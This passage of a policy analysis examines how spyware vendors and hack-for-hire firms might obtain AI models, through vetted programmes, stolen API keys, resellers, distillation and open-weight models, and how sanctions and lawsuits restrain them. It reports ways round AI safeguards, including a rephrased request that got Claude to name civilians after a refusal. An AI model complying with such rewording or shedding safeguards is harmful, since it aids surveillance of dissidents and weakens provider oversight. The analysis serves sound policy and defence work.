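| Small, without AI | 1 | 12 months | 1 | 37% |
| Small, AI halves lifetime | 2 | 6 months | 1 | 37% |
| Small, AI cuts lifetime to a third | 2 | 4 months | 0.67 | 51% |

With the shortest lifetime, both vendors lose a third of their stock. The time they spend with nothing to sell rises from about one day a year to about a week for the large vendor, and from a little over four months to just over six for the small one. The small vendor makes two chains a year, so it can replace a broken one sooner, but a government that wants to watch someone continuously may not wait.

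The formula somewhat overstates large vendors' advantage, because exploit chains don't always break independently. Several chains may share one component, and a new phone defence could disable many at once. Small vendors could also fill gaps by buying exploits from brokers, if the brokers had any that still worked.

### Who would survive?

Large vendors look strongest if exploits expire quickly, because they can replace expired exploits and spread the cost over many customers. They also employ the experts whom Dowd expects to gain most from AI on difficult targets. Ellis predicts that the market will split between a few suppliers of expensive chains and many sellers of simpler tools for local police, with fewer firms in between. Intellexa may be a good test because it buys many of its zero-days, so it should struggle if brokers' exploits become unreliable. Ellis accepts that the prediction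 would be wrong if firms like Intellexa survived.

Small entrants would do better if AI increased the supply of exploits much faster than phone makers could patch the flaws. They could also avoid competing for the hardest targets. Attackers are already turning patches into exploits faster than before, and an entrant could use AI to do this for older phones and sell the exploits cheaply. These exploits wouldn't work against a cautious target with a new iPhone, but many activists and journalists can't afford a new phone every few years.

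How long exploits last also affects the Atlantic Council's claims about sanctions and about governments building their own tools. If AI halves the cost of an exploit chain but also halves its life, a year of continuous access costs as much as before. A government that built its own tools would have to keep replacing them with no other customers to share the cost, so buying from a vendor might still be cheaper. Sanctions would also lose less of their effect, because a vendor would need steady income to replace expired exploits. *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* (Ofonagoro, 2026) raises the possibility that governments will have fewer exploits to use, whoever makes them.

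Both large and small vendors could lose if phone defences improved faster than anyone could break them. That had not happened by the end of 2025, when Google was still tracing many zero-days to vendors. But Apple's new memory protection had been available for only a few months, and protections like it take years to have their full effect.

If phones became too hard to hack, governments would still want to read people's messages, many of which are also in online accounts. Ellis notes that files leaked from the Chinese contractor i-Soon and a later US indictment show the firm charged $10,000 to $75,000 for each email account it broke into, far less than the millions that brokers offer for a phone exploit chain. Hack-for-hire firms could then take over some of the spyware vendors' customers.

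## Can these firms get the models they would need?

The OpenAI models that took over AISI's hardest practice network had their safeguards switched off. Ordinary customers get those models with the safeguards on, which makes them much less useful for an attack. SiliconANGLE reported that when OpenAI tested a set of advanced cybersecurity requests, the public version of GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version for vetted customers, completed 95%.

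A commercial intrusion firm that wants AI for its core work therefore needs a model that is capable enough and rarely refuses. It might get one through an ordinary account, a vetted programme for security professionals, or access that somebody else has stolen or resold. It could also run an open-weight model, build its own, or use one that a government client controls.

### Ordinary accounts

Much of the known misuse did not require the strongest models. All but one of the cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report, including the surveillance operations, involved Claude Haiku, Sonnet or Opus. The exception involved a Fable or Mythos-class model and was a case of illicit distillation, in which a company secretly uses one model's answers to train another.

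Fable was on general sale, so availability alone doesn't explain its absence from the other cases. Anthropic says that safeguards on Fable and Mythos greatly reduce their ability to do harmful cyber tasks. Those safeguards may have deterred attackers, but attackers may also have had little reason to switch from a model that already did what they wanted.

The providers' rules for ordinary accounts prohibit most of what a spyware vendor does. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits exploiting flaws in a system, or making tools that monitor devices, without the owner's authorisation. It also prohibits building or improving systems for tracking people without their consent. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to the policy tracker ConductAtlas. The policy doesn't exclude any industry, so an intrusion firm could presumably use Claude for tasks such as payroll.

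Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* similarly forbids malware and monitoring people without their consent. Google may make exceptions "where harms are outweighed by substantial benefits to the public". Vendors justify their own products in similar terms, but Google decides when the exception applies.

OpenAI's *Usage policies*, in force since 20 November 2026, forbid breaking into other people's systems and profiling people without authorisation. Customers also need OpenAI's approval for any national security, law enforcement or intelligence purpose. A vendor would need that approval even if its only client were a police force that always had a warrant.

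These rules affect the firms unequally. A vendor that uses an ordinary account to ask for a phone exploit will probably be refused, but it can still get help with the console its customers use or the database behind it. Hack-for-hire firms and surveillance contractors lose less, because most of what they ask for looks innocent.

### Programmes for vetted customers

Security professionals sometimes have to write exploits, because a working attack is the best proof that a flaw is serious. Providers therefore let them apply for models with fewer refusals. The main programmes in late 2026 are Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, OpenAI's Daybreak and Google DeepMind's Fairwind Program.

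| Programme | Attack-related work it allows | Use on behalf of customers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development and offensive tools | Needs separate approval for each service |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Exploit development and testing on systems the user owns or has permission to test | Outside Daybreak's terms; OpenAI has a separate partner programme |
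| Google, Fairwind | Authorised threat simulation, reverse engineering and malware analysis, for defence or research | Only internal security teams may have access |

Only organisations can apply for the tiers in the table, so the independent researchers who supply many exploit brokers can't get access unless they work for a company that qualifies. Anthropic and OpenAI also have lower tiers for defensive work, and individuals can join those.

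A testing firm that wants Anthropic's Red Team Access must provide evidence such as a professional accreditation or recent public credit for finding a flaw. It must also run background checks on its staff, and Anthropic keeps records of what approved users do to look for misuse. The accreditation and the credit show that a firm is real and skilled, but not who buys its work, and an intrusion firm with a legitimate testing business might well have both.

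Some providers screen applicants for access. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* form asks whether the applicant is a government body or works on behalf of one. Google DeepMind examines an applicant's security history and "record of ethical operations". That check could be the hardest for well-known vendors like NSO Group and Intellexa to pass, but it may do little to stop a new company with no history.

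An earlier version of the page for Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, from October 2026, listed reasons Anthropic might turn an organisation down, including that its main business was not cyber defence. Anthropic also took "a more cautious approach" to organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, who are intrusion firms' typical clients, because it considered these organisations more likely to pass on or repurpose what they got. The later version omits these reasons, and it is unclear whether Anthropic still applies them.

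### Could a lawful vendor qualify?

Suppose a police force in a democracy gets a warrant to hack a suspect's phone and buys spyware from a licensed vendor. The operation may be legal, but the suspect owns the phone and has not agreed to it. Anthropic's policy requires the authorisation of the system's owner, so the vendor could not use Claude to build the spyware, even with the warrant. OpenAI's Daybreak rules require "proper authorization" without specifying that it must come from the owner. The vendor could argue that a warrant is enough, but it would still need OpenAI's approval for law enforcement work.

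The rules are harder to apply at the start of a vendor's work, when its engineers look for flaws in phones the vendor has bought. Anthropic and OpenAI both allow research on systems the user owns, and an honest researcher may be doing the same work. The researcher then reports the flaw to the phone's maker, while the vendor sells it to a government, but the AI company may not see either the report or the sale.

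A government client might help a vendor get an exception. Anthropic may adapt its restrictions in contracts with certain government customers if it thinks the safeguards are adequate, but that provision covers the government, and it isn't clear that a vendor could use it too. OpenAI can grant exceptions to "specific partners", which might include companies, but an exception covers only the partner and the use that OpenAI approved.

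OpenAI's principles for national security work rule out mass domestic surveillance and uses that evade legal oversight, but not intelligence or offensive military operations. OpenAI gives priority to the United States and its allies, but also considers a partner's respect for human rights. A firm like Trenchant, which sold only to the United States and its allies, would therefore have a much better case for access to OpenAI's models than one that sells to any government that will pay.

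A lawful vendor that does genuine defensive testing could probably join a vetted programme for that work. It could not use Anthropic's or Google's programme to make spyware. OpenAI's rules leave a narrow possibility of an exception for a vendor with the right client, but OpenAI has published no example of a spyware vendor getting one.

Spyware vendors' government clients may get access to these models more easily than the vendors themselves. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) lists vetted-access partnerships with eight countries, including Australia, France, Germany and Poland, and with EU institutions. Poland's anticorruption bureau once bought Pegasus. The partnerships are for cyber defence, so they don't give that bureau a tool for spying, but they show that a country can be both a trusted partner of an AI company and a past customer of a spyware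 vendor.

However, Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) reported in April that government applicants to OpenAI's programme went through the same vetting as commercial ones.

### How long do the strongest models stay restricted?

Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of organisations in April 2026, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Others then spent two months lobbying for access, according to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity*, and in June Anthropic extended it to more than 200 companies and governments. By August, the next model, Mythos 5, was available in Anthropic's Claude Security product (Anthropic, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). Since October, individuals have been able to apply to use Mythos models for defensive work.

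OpenAI moved faster with GPT-6 Astra. SiliconANGLE reported that only a limited number of Daybreak customers had it at launch, but that OpenAI planned to release it more widely within days.

A delay like this gives defenders time to fix flaws before attackers have the same model, but it doesn't keep the model from an intrusion firm for long. Restrictions on what the model will do last longer. OpenAI sells GPT-6.2 Astra with standard safeguards to ordinary customers and reduces its refusals only for members of Daybreak Red. The specialised GPT-6 Cyber requires further approval. A spyware vendor would most want a model to find zero-days and develop exploit chains. The Stack, a technology news site, reports that OpenAI designed GPT-6 Cyber's predecessor, GPT-5.6-Cyber, partly for those two tasks.

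As programmes grow, they become harder to police. Google's Fairwind had more than 650 partners when it launched in September (Flynn, 2026, *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*). If each of 650 partners had a one-in-a-thousand chance of an employee misusing its access in a given year, the chance of at least one such case would be 1 − 0.999⁶⁵⁰, or about 48%. The one-in-a-thousand figure is invented, but even a firm that chooses its customers carefully can have a dishonest insider, as Trenchant did when its general manager sold its exploits to a Russian broker.

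### Stolen and resold access

Criminals run a busy trade in access to AI models. Companies that build products on a model use digital keys to access it, and sometimes accidentally expose those keys in apps or published code. Thieves collect the keys, brokers sell them, and unauthorised resellers use them to offer cheap access until they stop working.

Anthropic says a stolen key gives thieves something to sell, computing power at someone else's expense, and cover, because their activity appears to come from the key's owner. The French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties ran the campaign on stolen keys for a month. A ShinyHunters affiliate used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

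A stolen key normally gives a thief only the access its owner had. Most owners have ordinary access, so the safeguards stay on. Keys with vetted access would be far more valuable, but Anthropic is ending the use of long-lived keys in its vetted programme, which should make leaked keys from it less useful.

The most ambitious known attempt to get a restricted model came from GTG-50020, Anthropic's name for a Russian-speaking extortionist who attacked about thirty AI companies. The extortionist had previously broken into hotel booking and financial technology platforms, and tried to get $1.5 million to $2.5 million for 26 gigabytes of one victim's data. The extortionist then stole keys for several providers' models from an AI vendor.

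GTG-50020 stole ordinary access fairly easily, but it also tried more than a dozen ways to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and all of them failed. It never got into Anthropic's own systems. This actor's failure doesn't show how well the same defences would hold up against a state service or a well-funded company.

Buying access from an unauthorised reseller would be a poor choice for a spyware vendor. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold cheap "Claude" access that ran on a different model, and also stole its customers' Claude accounts. Some resellers save their customers' conversations and sell them to AI developers. A vendor that discussed a million-dollar exploit over such a service could reveal it to the reseller and to anyone who buys the conversations.

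Even a firm that pays a legitimate foreign provider may not know whose model it is using. Anthropic found that two Chinese AI companies, Moonshot and DeepSeek, had secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude. Some of these requests came from engineers who were building a case management system for a Chinese city's police and thought they were using DeepSeek. A surveillance contractor that avoided American models for fear of being caught could still be sending its work to one.

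### Open-weight models

An open-weight model avoids most of these problems. A firm can run it on its own computers, as Mali's intelligence service does, without applying for access or showing its exploits to a provider.

An open-weight model may also be more useful than a stronger model that refuses. If a hosted model could do 90% of a vendor's exploit work but refused all but 1.5% of the requests, the vendor would get less than 2% of the work from it. An open-weight model that could do only 40% of the work but never refused would do the full 40%. The 1.5% comes from OpenAI's test of especially sensitive requests, and the other figures are invented. The stronger model would still be more useful for ordinary programming.

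The best open-weight models are months behind the best closed ones overall, but the gap in hacking tasks is uncertain. Flynn, a Google security executive, writes that smaller open-weight models might struggle to fix complicated flaws, and that users would have to build their own tools around them. Google was launching a competing product at the time. Fixing a flaw also differs from exploiting one, though both require a detailed understanding of the code.

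AISI's 4.7-month doubling time for the length of hacking tasks that models can complete gives a rough measure of how far a delay would set open-weight models back. If they follow the same path *L* months later, they can complete tasks 2^(−*L*/4.7) times as long as the leading model can. When the leading model could complete a 20-hour task, a model six months behind could complete one of about eight hours (41% as long), and a model a year behind could complete one of about three and a half hours (17%).

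The effect on a real operation could be larger or smaller than those numbers imply. An open-weight model as good as GPT-5.6 Sol, which never got through AISI's hardest network, might be useless against a similar network without an expert's help. But Claude Code solved RAND's harder challenges in April 2026. If open-weight models were eight months behind in December, they would already be able to do the same.

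Zhipu's behaviour suggests that Chinese models still trailed leading American ones in cyber abilities in 2026. Before releasing GLM 5.3, the Chinese developer tried to copy these abilities from leading American models through distillation. Anthropic says Zhipu first tried Fable, gave up when safeguards degraded the results, and switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's top model because it thought their safeguards were weaker. Zhipu would have had little reason to do this if its own model had already been as good.

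Distillation could also help close the gap. Anthropic found that it can pass on dangerous cyber abilities even when the copied conversations contain little about hacking, and that the original model's safeguards do not carry over. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping competitors from copying Claude, but OpenAI also predicts, in its cybersecurity plan, that these abilities won't stay with a few American companies for long, partly because open-source alternatives keep improving.

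### In-house and government models

A spyware vendor probably could not afford to train a frontier model from scratch. It could more plausibly take an open-weight model and train it further on its own exploits. iVerify argues that the techniques for turning iPhone flaws into exploits are private, and a vendor that has sold phone spyware for ten years has an archive of them that no AI company can legally buy. The resulting model might be weaker than GPT-6 Cyber in general but better at developing phone exploits. This is speculation, since no vendor is known to have done it.

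Some governments can get models that no hacking or spyware firm could buy. OpenAI offers custom models for national security on a limited basis, and the first partnership under its OpenAI for Government initiative was a contract with the US Defense Department worth up to $200 million. Anthropic has also built custom models for national security customers, and has described American agencies using Claude for intelligence analysis and cyber operations. Most countries that buy spyware have no such arrangement with an AI developer.

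These firms may instead want models of their own. Shalev Hulio, a co-founder of NSO Group, now runs Dream, which sells AI-based cyber defence to governments. *‘You want to control your own AI’* (Collins, 2026) reported in October that Hulio had urged governments to adopt "sovereign AI", meaning AI under their own control, and to rely less on American AI. His argument is not evidence of misuse. Dream would presumably benefit if governments agreed, but they have their own reasons to worry about depending on a foreign company that can change its rules or withdraw its service.

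Sovereign AI would also free a government's contractors from AI companies' usage policies. A spyware vendor could use its client's model on its client's computers, under rules the client chose. Whether those rules restrained the vendor would depend on the country's courts and parliament, and many spyware scandals have happened in countries where these institutions were weak.

### A company with a name

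A registered firm has clear advantages over a criminal in getting a capable model. It can rent or buy the expensive processors that the largest open-weight models need, and pay engineers to adapt them. It may also have real security work to cite when it applies for access to a model. A criminal gang could afford some of this but would struggle to hire openly, and a lone hacker usually can't afford any of it.

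Spyware firms are easier for a provider to refuse than criminals using stolen API keys, because the provider can look up a company by name. Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue to cut off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Spyware vendors are much smaller customers, so a provider would lose almost no revenue by refusing them.

Refusing a company access doesn't always stop it from using a model. Anthropic says the Chinese technology company Alibaba used thousands of fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026. Few intrusion firms could organise anything that large, but they would need far less. One subscriber was enough to build most of Mali's surveillance platform. Alibaba targeted the Opus models, though, and Anthropic had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview.

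A hack-for-hire firm can do most of its work with an ordinary account, and can open another if it loses the first. A spyware vendor would gain more from restricted models but would have to reveal more to use them. For its most secret work, the vendor would probably do better running an open-weight model on its own machines, even one several months out of date, because its engineers can make up for some of the model's shortcomings.

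## What restrains these firms, and does it reach their use of AI?

AI companies can't monitor a spyware vendor that runs a model on its own machines. But the vendor still needs a bank, suppliers and customers. Governments and courts can put pressure on all of these, though most of the rules they use date from before AI could do much hacking.

### Blacklists and sanctions

The United States uses two lists against these firms, the Commerce Department's export blacklist, known as the Entity List, and the Treasury's sanctions list. Commerce added NSO Group and Candiru to the Entity List in November 2021. Techdirt's *Israeli Malware Merchants NSO Group, Candiru Added To Commerce Department Export Blacklist* (2021) reports that the listing came with a "presumption of denial", meaning that officials expect to refuse any application for an export licence. The Treasury's sanctions go much further,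 freezing the American assets of a person or company and forbidding Americans to do almost any business with them.

The Entity List covers goods, software and technology but not investment, so an American company could still invest in Candiru in 2025. The listing also did not put Candiru out of business, as the attacks on Al Jazeera showed.

The United States treated Intellexa more harshly. In March 2024 the Treasury sanctioned five of its companies, its founder Tal Dilian, and Sara Hamou, who managed its corporate network. According to the investigative journalism network ICIJ, the Treasury accused Intellexa of spreading surveillance technology to authoritarian regimes and said users of its Predator spyware had spied on American officials. In September 2024 the Treasury sanctioned five more people and an offshore company. By then, ICIJ reported, Intellexa had sold to Egypt's intelligence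 services and a paramilitary group in Sudan.

On 30 December 2025 the Treasury took three of the seven people off the list. The Record's *Treasury removes sanctions for three executives tied to spyware maker Intellexa* names them as Hamou, Merom Harpaz and Andrea Gambazzi. The Treasury told Reuters that the removal was part of its "normal administrative process" after a petition, Satter reported. That statement does not explain why officials found the petition persuasive.

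Earlier in December, Google had warned that Intellexa was evading the restrictions, and Amnesty International and others had found Predator still in use against activists and journalists. Senate staff from both parties had then asked for a briefing on the evasion, but the Treasury lifted the sanctions on three people without giving one. Five senators complained in a letter published by the U.S. Senate (2026), pointing out that one of the three had turned out to be the true owner of the company with the distribution rights to Predator. They also cited a law from the previous administration that makes it US policy to "act decisively" against the threat from foreign spyware. Dilian and three other people stayed on the list, as did the companies.

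Hack-for-hire firms have faced less pressure, though three US lawmakers want BellTroX, CyberRoot and the former Appin on the Entity List. *Lawmakers call on Treasury to sanction hackers-for-hire* (Starks, 2026) reports the lawmakers' claim that the firms worked for the government of Qatar against opponents of its World Cup bid. The article mistakenly attributes the Entity List to the Treasury. Executives at all three companies have denied wrongdoing, according to Reuters' *US lawmakers call on American government to blacklist three Indian hack-for-hire firms* (2026). Appin is now called Sunkissed Organic Farms, so a supplier that screened its customers for the name "Appin" would miss it.

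### What US agencies may buy

In March 2023, President Biden ordered US agencies not to use commercial spyware that poses a significant security risk to the US government or a significant risk of misuse by foreign governments. The order was partly meant to give vendors an economic reason to drop clients who spy on journalists, since vendors want the United States as a customer. But it does not ban all commercial spyware, and it leaves much of the judgement to the agency that wants to buy.

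The order still appears to be in force, and at least one agency has bought spyware anyway. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) bought Graphite, which is made by the Israeli vendor Paragon and can secretly take over a phone and collect messages, photos and locations. In July 2026, CBS News' *Sen. Gary Peters wants ICE to explain why it bought spyware* reported that the senior Democrat on the Senate's homeland security committee was demanding an explanation. The agency's former acting director, Todd Lyons, had told Congress that he approved such tools for use against foreign terrorist organisations and fentanyl traffickers. IBTimes UK's *ICE Authorised Commercial Spyware Later Linked to a Tool That Can Hack* (2026) reported that Congress is also looking into a $2 million contract with Paragon.

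ICE may have concluded that Graphite meets the order's test, perhaps because Paragon now has American investors. But the Italian government had used Paragon's spyware on human rights defenders, which is close to the misuse the order describes. If that history does not rule out a purchase, other vendors have less reason to choose their clients carefully.

ICE's biggest known purchase of this kind probably falls outside the order, which covers products that break into devices remotely. *ICE Quietly Splurges Cash on Phone-Hacking Tech* (Neal, 2026) reports that the agency set aside $96 million over five years for systems from Cellebrite, another Israeli company, up from $35.5 million in its 2019 deal. Cellebrite's systems extract data from devices that officers already hold.

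### Export licences and the Pall Mall code

Export licensing lets a government stop a sale before anyone is hacked. More than 40 countries coordinate their export rules through the Wassenaar Arrangement, which has covered systems for delivering and controlling intrusion software since 2013. Israel is not a member but has its own licensing system.

How well export licensing works depends on the government that issues the licences. Israel's defence ministry licensed NSO's sales of Pegasus, including sales to governments that later used it against their critics. A government may approve a doubtful sale because it wants good relations with the buyer or a strong domestic industry. Vendors can also sell through a subsidiary or reseller in a country with weaker rules. Some surveillance involves no export of this kind, as in Mali, where the consultant who built the country's platform was probably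 working in Bamako with a Claude subscription.

Britain and France started the Pall Mall Process in February 2024 to get governments to agree on how to handle this trade. Its 2025 code of practice asks states to control exports, use intrusion tools lawfully and precisely, oversee their own agencies, and be more open about what they do. The code's supporters at launch included Greece, Italy and Poland, each of which has had its own spyware scandal, but not Israel. The code is voluntary, and a state that ignores it faces no penalty. It may still be useful, because journalists and opposition politicians can ask a government that supported it why it isn't doing what it promised.

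### The case for lawful hacking

The Pall Mall code is not meant to abolish the trade, because many governments think they need it. Police with a warrant could once get a suspect's calls from the telephone company. Services such as WhatsApp now encrypt messages so that only the sender and recipient can read them, which leaves the company with nothing readable to hand over. Investigators may then have to read the messages on the phone itself. Vendors say they sell tools for this to agencies that could not build their own, for use against terrorists and serious criminals.

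This is a reasonable argument. Hacking one suspect's phone under a warrant is also far less intrusive than recording a whole country's calls, and a government that can't hack suspects' phones this way may be more tempted to record everyone's calls.

Critics reply that governments have repeatedly used these tools on people who were neither terrorists nor criminals. In testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee, Citizen Lab director Ronald Deibert raised the use of Pegasus against people close to the murdered Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi (Deibert 2026, *The Coming Tsunami of Transnational Repression*). In September 2026 the Citizen Lab confirmed a Pegasus infection on the iPhone of a member of Serbia's student protest movement (Citizen Lab, *Counterintelligence for civil society*).

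Carine Kanimba's case shows how broadly a counter-terrorism justification can be applied. She was campaigning for the release of her father, the Rwandan dissident Paul Rusesabagina, who was in prison and on trial in Rwanda on terrorism charges. A forensic examination found that Pegasus was probably active on her phone while she met European officials, including Belgium's foreign minister. "It is horrifying to me that they knew everything I was doing," she said, as quoted by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University.

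These cases show that abuse happens but not how common it is. Agencies keep their lawful operations secret, and researchers mostly examine the phones of activists and journalists who ask for help, not those of drug traffickers. Even if a vendor is right that most of its customers' targets are criminals, its product may still have helped put dissidents in prison.

The main disagreement is over who oversees the hacking. The argument for lawful hacking is fairly strong where a judge approves each operation and someone outside the agency reviews it afterwards. It is weak where the only safeguard is the vendor's word that it chooses its customers carefully, because neither the vendor nor the customer is likely to publish the evidence needed to check that claim.

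### WhatsApp against NSO

WhatsApp sued NSO in 2019 over Pegasus attacks on about 1,400 of its users. In 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp $167 million in punitive damages, but the judge found this excessive and reduced it by almost 98% (Kovacs, 2025, *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million*). NSO's total bill came to $4.4 million, less than the broker Crowdfense offers for one zero-click iPhone exploit chain.

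Hamilton also issued a permanent injunction barring NSO from targeting WhatsApp or its users. This could have mattered more than the money, since many of the NSO customers' targets use WhatsApp. In June 2026 Meta, WhatsApp's owner, said it had disrupted new phishing attempts linked to NSO and would ask the court to hold NSO in contempt (The Straits Times' *Meta takes legal action against Israeli spyware firm NSO* (2026)).

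Judge Hamilton refused in October to hold NSO in contempt. Meta's evidence came from one of its investigators, who had found 23 new WhatsApp accounts that resembled NSO's earlier test accounts and connected to infrastructure that NSO was known to control. Meta would not explain in detail how the investigator had found them, because it feared that spyware companies would learn to avoid detection. Hamilton ruled that WhatsApp had taken "a calculated risk" by holding back so much and had not provided clear and convincing evidence, according to *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt* (Smalley, 2026). Hamilton did not find that NSO had obeyed the injunction, which remains in place.

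Apple had dropped its suit against NSO in September 2024 for a similar reason. Natalia Krapiva, a lawyer at the digital rights group Access Now, told Smalley that forcing companies to reveal their methods would lead to "complete impunity for the spyware industry". That is a little overstated, because WhatsApp won the main case. But proving each new violation may be harder than proving the first attack, since the defendant has had years to study how it got caught.

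An AI company that sued an intrusion firm for misusing its model would have the same problem, because it would have to show how it linked the accounts to the firm. The accounts might be in a freelancer's name, and the company might have linked them to the firm through patterns in the requests, which it also uses to find other attackers.

### Which rules apply to an AI model?

Most of these measures restrict either what a firm can obtain or what it can sell and do. Which of these a measure restricts largely determines whether it affects the firm's use of AI.

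| Measure | Effect on the firm's access to AI | Effect on what the firm makes with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Restricts non-public American software; doubtful for models used online | None |
| Treasury sanctions | American companies may not serve the firm | Americans may not buy it |
| 2023 order | None | US agencies may not use it if it is risky spyware |
| Export licences | Little or none | The firm needs a licence to sell controlled tools abroad |
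| WhatsApp injunction | None | NSO may not use it against WhatsApp |
| Pall Mall code | No duties for AI companies | Participating states promise to control its sale and use |

Reuters writes that adding the Indian firms to the Entity List would cut them off from American software and cloud infrastructure. It might, because large companies often avoid listed customers altogether, but it is less clear that the law would require this. The Commerce Department has generally treated using software on somebody else's server as a service, not an export, so an AI company might be free to keep a listed firm as a customer. Software that anyone can download, including most open-weight models, generally falls outside the export rules.

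Treasury sanctions are much clearer, because they cover services as well as goods. An American provider may not sell Intellexa's sanctioned companies a subscription, even for payroll. The ban also covers any company that sanctioned people own at least half of, whether or not the Treasury has named it. The Treasury lifted its sanctions on Harpaz, Gambazzi and Hamou in December 2025, so their ownership of a new company would no longer prevent an American provider from legally accepting it as a customer.

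Rules about products and attacks can cover work done with AI without mentioning AI. Spyware needs the same export licence whether a person or a model found the flaw it exploits, and NSO would violate the injunction if it phished WhatsApp users with messages that a model wrote. But these rules don't limit volume, so a licensed vendor that used AI to make twice as many exploit chains for the same approved customers might not need further permission.

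Export controls could someday cover specialised models. The Wassenaar rules apply to software specially designed to create or deliver intrusion software. A general-purpose model does not meet that description, but a model that a vendor had trained on its own archive of phone exploits might. The vendor could then need a licence to sell the model abroad, though not to use it in its own country.

### What a ban achieves

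AI companies' own rules are the only ones aimed directly at this use of AI. Anthropic banned the accounts involved in every surveillance case it published in September 2026 and used what it learned to improve its detection. When an operation affected people beyond Anthropic's platform, the company also shared identifying details with other companies and authorities, according to *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026), a summary on the civil society site anoni.net.

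A ban stops a user from getting more help from a model, but the user keeps whatever the model has already produced. Anthropic could not switch off Mali's surveillance platform, for example, because it ran on local models. A ban therefore achieves more the earlier it comes. S2T's platform was still a pilot when Anthropic banned the account, so that ban probably did more good than the one in Mali.

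If the contractor opens an account with another provider within two weeks, even an early ban delays it by two weeks at most. This is the best reason for providers to share identifying details, since a ban is much more effective if other companies recognise the same customer. Sharing also lets social media platforms act, for instance against the 255 synthetic accounts that S2T's operator had ready. But email addresses and payment cards are easy to replace, and some of the people Anthropic caught were already using virtual private networks to hide that they were in countries it does not serve.

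Refusals take effect earlier than bans but are easy to get around. In one domestic surveillance case, Claude refused to write a report. The user reworded the request, and Claude produced guidance that named ten civilians. A person who had refused the first request would probably have remembered it and been suspicious of the second.

### Three proposals from the Citizen Lab

*How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression* (Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen, 2026) sets out what AI companies should do beyond this. The three Citizen Lab researchers published the article on the website Just Security in October. It covers governments that intimidate exiles and diaspora communities, and all its AI cases come from Anthropic's September report.

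The researchers argue that AI reduces the need for translators, analysts and engineers, and lets a few staff turn scattered posts into files on people's contacts, politics and whereabouts. A government could use such files to follow someone, coerce them or recruit an informant. The researchers acknowledge that Anthropic's report does not show any of this leading to a physical attack, and that it covers only what one company could detect in a short period.

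The recommendations are based on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, under which companies should address the harm they are involved in. Under these recommendations, AI companies should treat transnational repression as a separate category of threat and act in three areas.

**Disclosure and notification.** Pundyk and colleagues praise the detail in Anthropic's report and suspect that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI encounter similar operations. Without a standard form of reporting, outsiders can't compare these operations. The researchers also want companies to warn the people targeted. Apple and Google already warn their own users when they believe state-backed hackers have attacked them. But an exile whose posts somebody has fed into Claude may never have used it, and Anthropic may have no way to contact them. The researchers therefore suggest warning whole communities,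 in languages and formats they understand.

A general warning might frighten many people whom nobody was watching. The researchers found in earlier interviews that such threats lead people to censor themselves and withdraw from activism, and a vague warning could have the same effect. A warning would be more useful if it described what the operator was looking for and what people could do about it.

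**Detection and refusal.** The researchers advise AI companies to look for accounts that combine social media monitoring, geolocation, profiling of people's vulnerabilities and guesses about their politics. Each has ordinary uses, but together they can indicate a system for finding and pressuring dissidents. The researchers also advise against relying on words that obviously suggest repression.

Looking for combinations of activities reduces false alarms, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a provider has 10 million innocent accounts, and each of the four activities occurs independently in 2% of them. Flagging every account with at least one activity would produce about 776,000 false alarms, far too many for people to review. Requiring all four would produce about two, but would miss S2T's platform, which, as Anthropic described it, had only three because it did not look for personal vulnerabilities.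 Requiring at least three would catch it and produce about 315 false alarms, which a small team could review.

The real number would be higher, because the activities are not independent. Researchers who study conflicts, for instance, may monitor posts, locate their authors and assess their politics for good reasons. The method would also do little about hack-for-hire firms or spyware vendors, because asking for a polite email to a lawyer or for help with a software error involves none of the four activities.

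**Evidence preservation.** The researchers also urge companies to preserve evidence of these operations. This would make later lawsuits and prosecutions more realistic, because a banned account's history may be the best record of whom an operator targeted and why. WhatsApp's failed contempt motion suggests that a company must also be willing to show the evidence to a court. Keeping the evidence also creates a risk, because a file of everything an intelligence service's contractor collected about exiles would be dangerous if stolen.

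By 8 November, anoni.net had found no public reply from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or xAI. That was only four weeks after the article appeared, and a company may change its practice without announcing it.

### Are companies easier to restrain?

Registered companies are easier to sue than intelligence services. Citizen Lab's *How to Combat Transnational Repression* (2026), which summarises an article by Anstis and Michaelsen, explains that victims of foreign governments run into state immunity, the limits of national courts' jurisdiction and geopolitical interests. NSO claimed the same immunity as its government customers, but American courts rejected the claim. WhatsApp could therefore win a verdict and an injunction against NSO, though it would have had little chance against most of the governments that used Pegasus.

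The comparison with criminals is closer. A ransomware gang won't turn up in court to defend itself, and its members may live where American police can't arrest them. But a gang member who is caught usually goes to prison, whereas a company usually pays damages or loses some suppliers. People in the commercial hacking trade have also gone to prison, including the Israeli detective Aviram Azari and Trenchant's former general manager. Prosecutors could arrest both for ordinary crimes, without special rules about spyware.

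NSO is still in business after five years on the Entity List and a permanent injunction, and Meta says it continues to target WhatsApp users. It should be easier to restrain than most such firms, because it is famous, has a fixed identity and has fought its case in court. Even so, the restrictions may have hurt it. The phishing that Meta reported required targets to click a link, while the 2019 attacks did not. NSO may have lost its zero-click attack on WhatsApp and found it too risky or expensive to replace. It may also have kept its best attacks for targets Meta can't observe.

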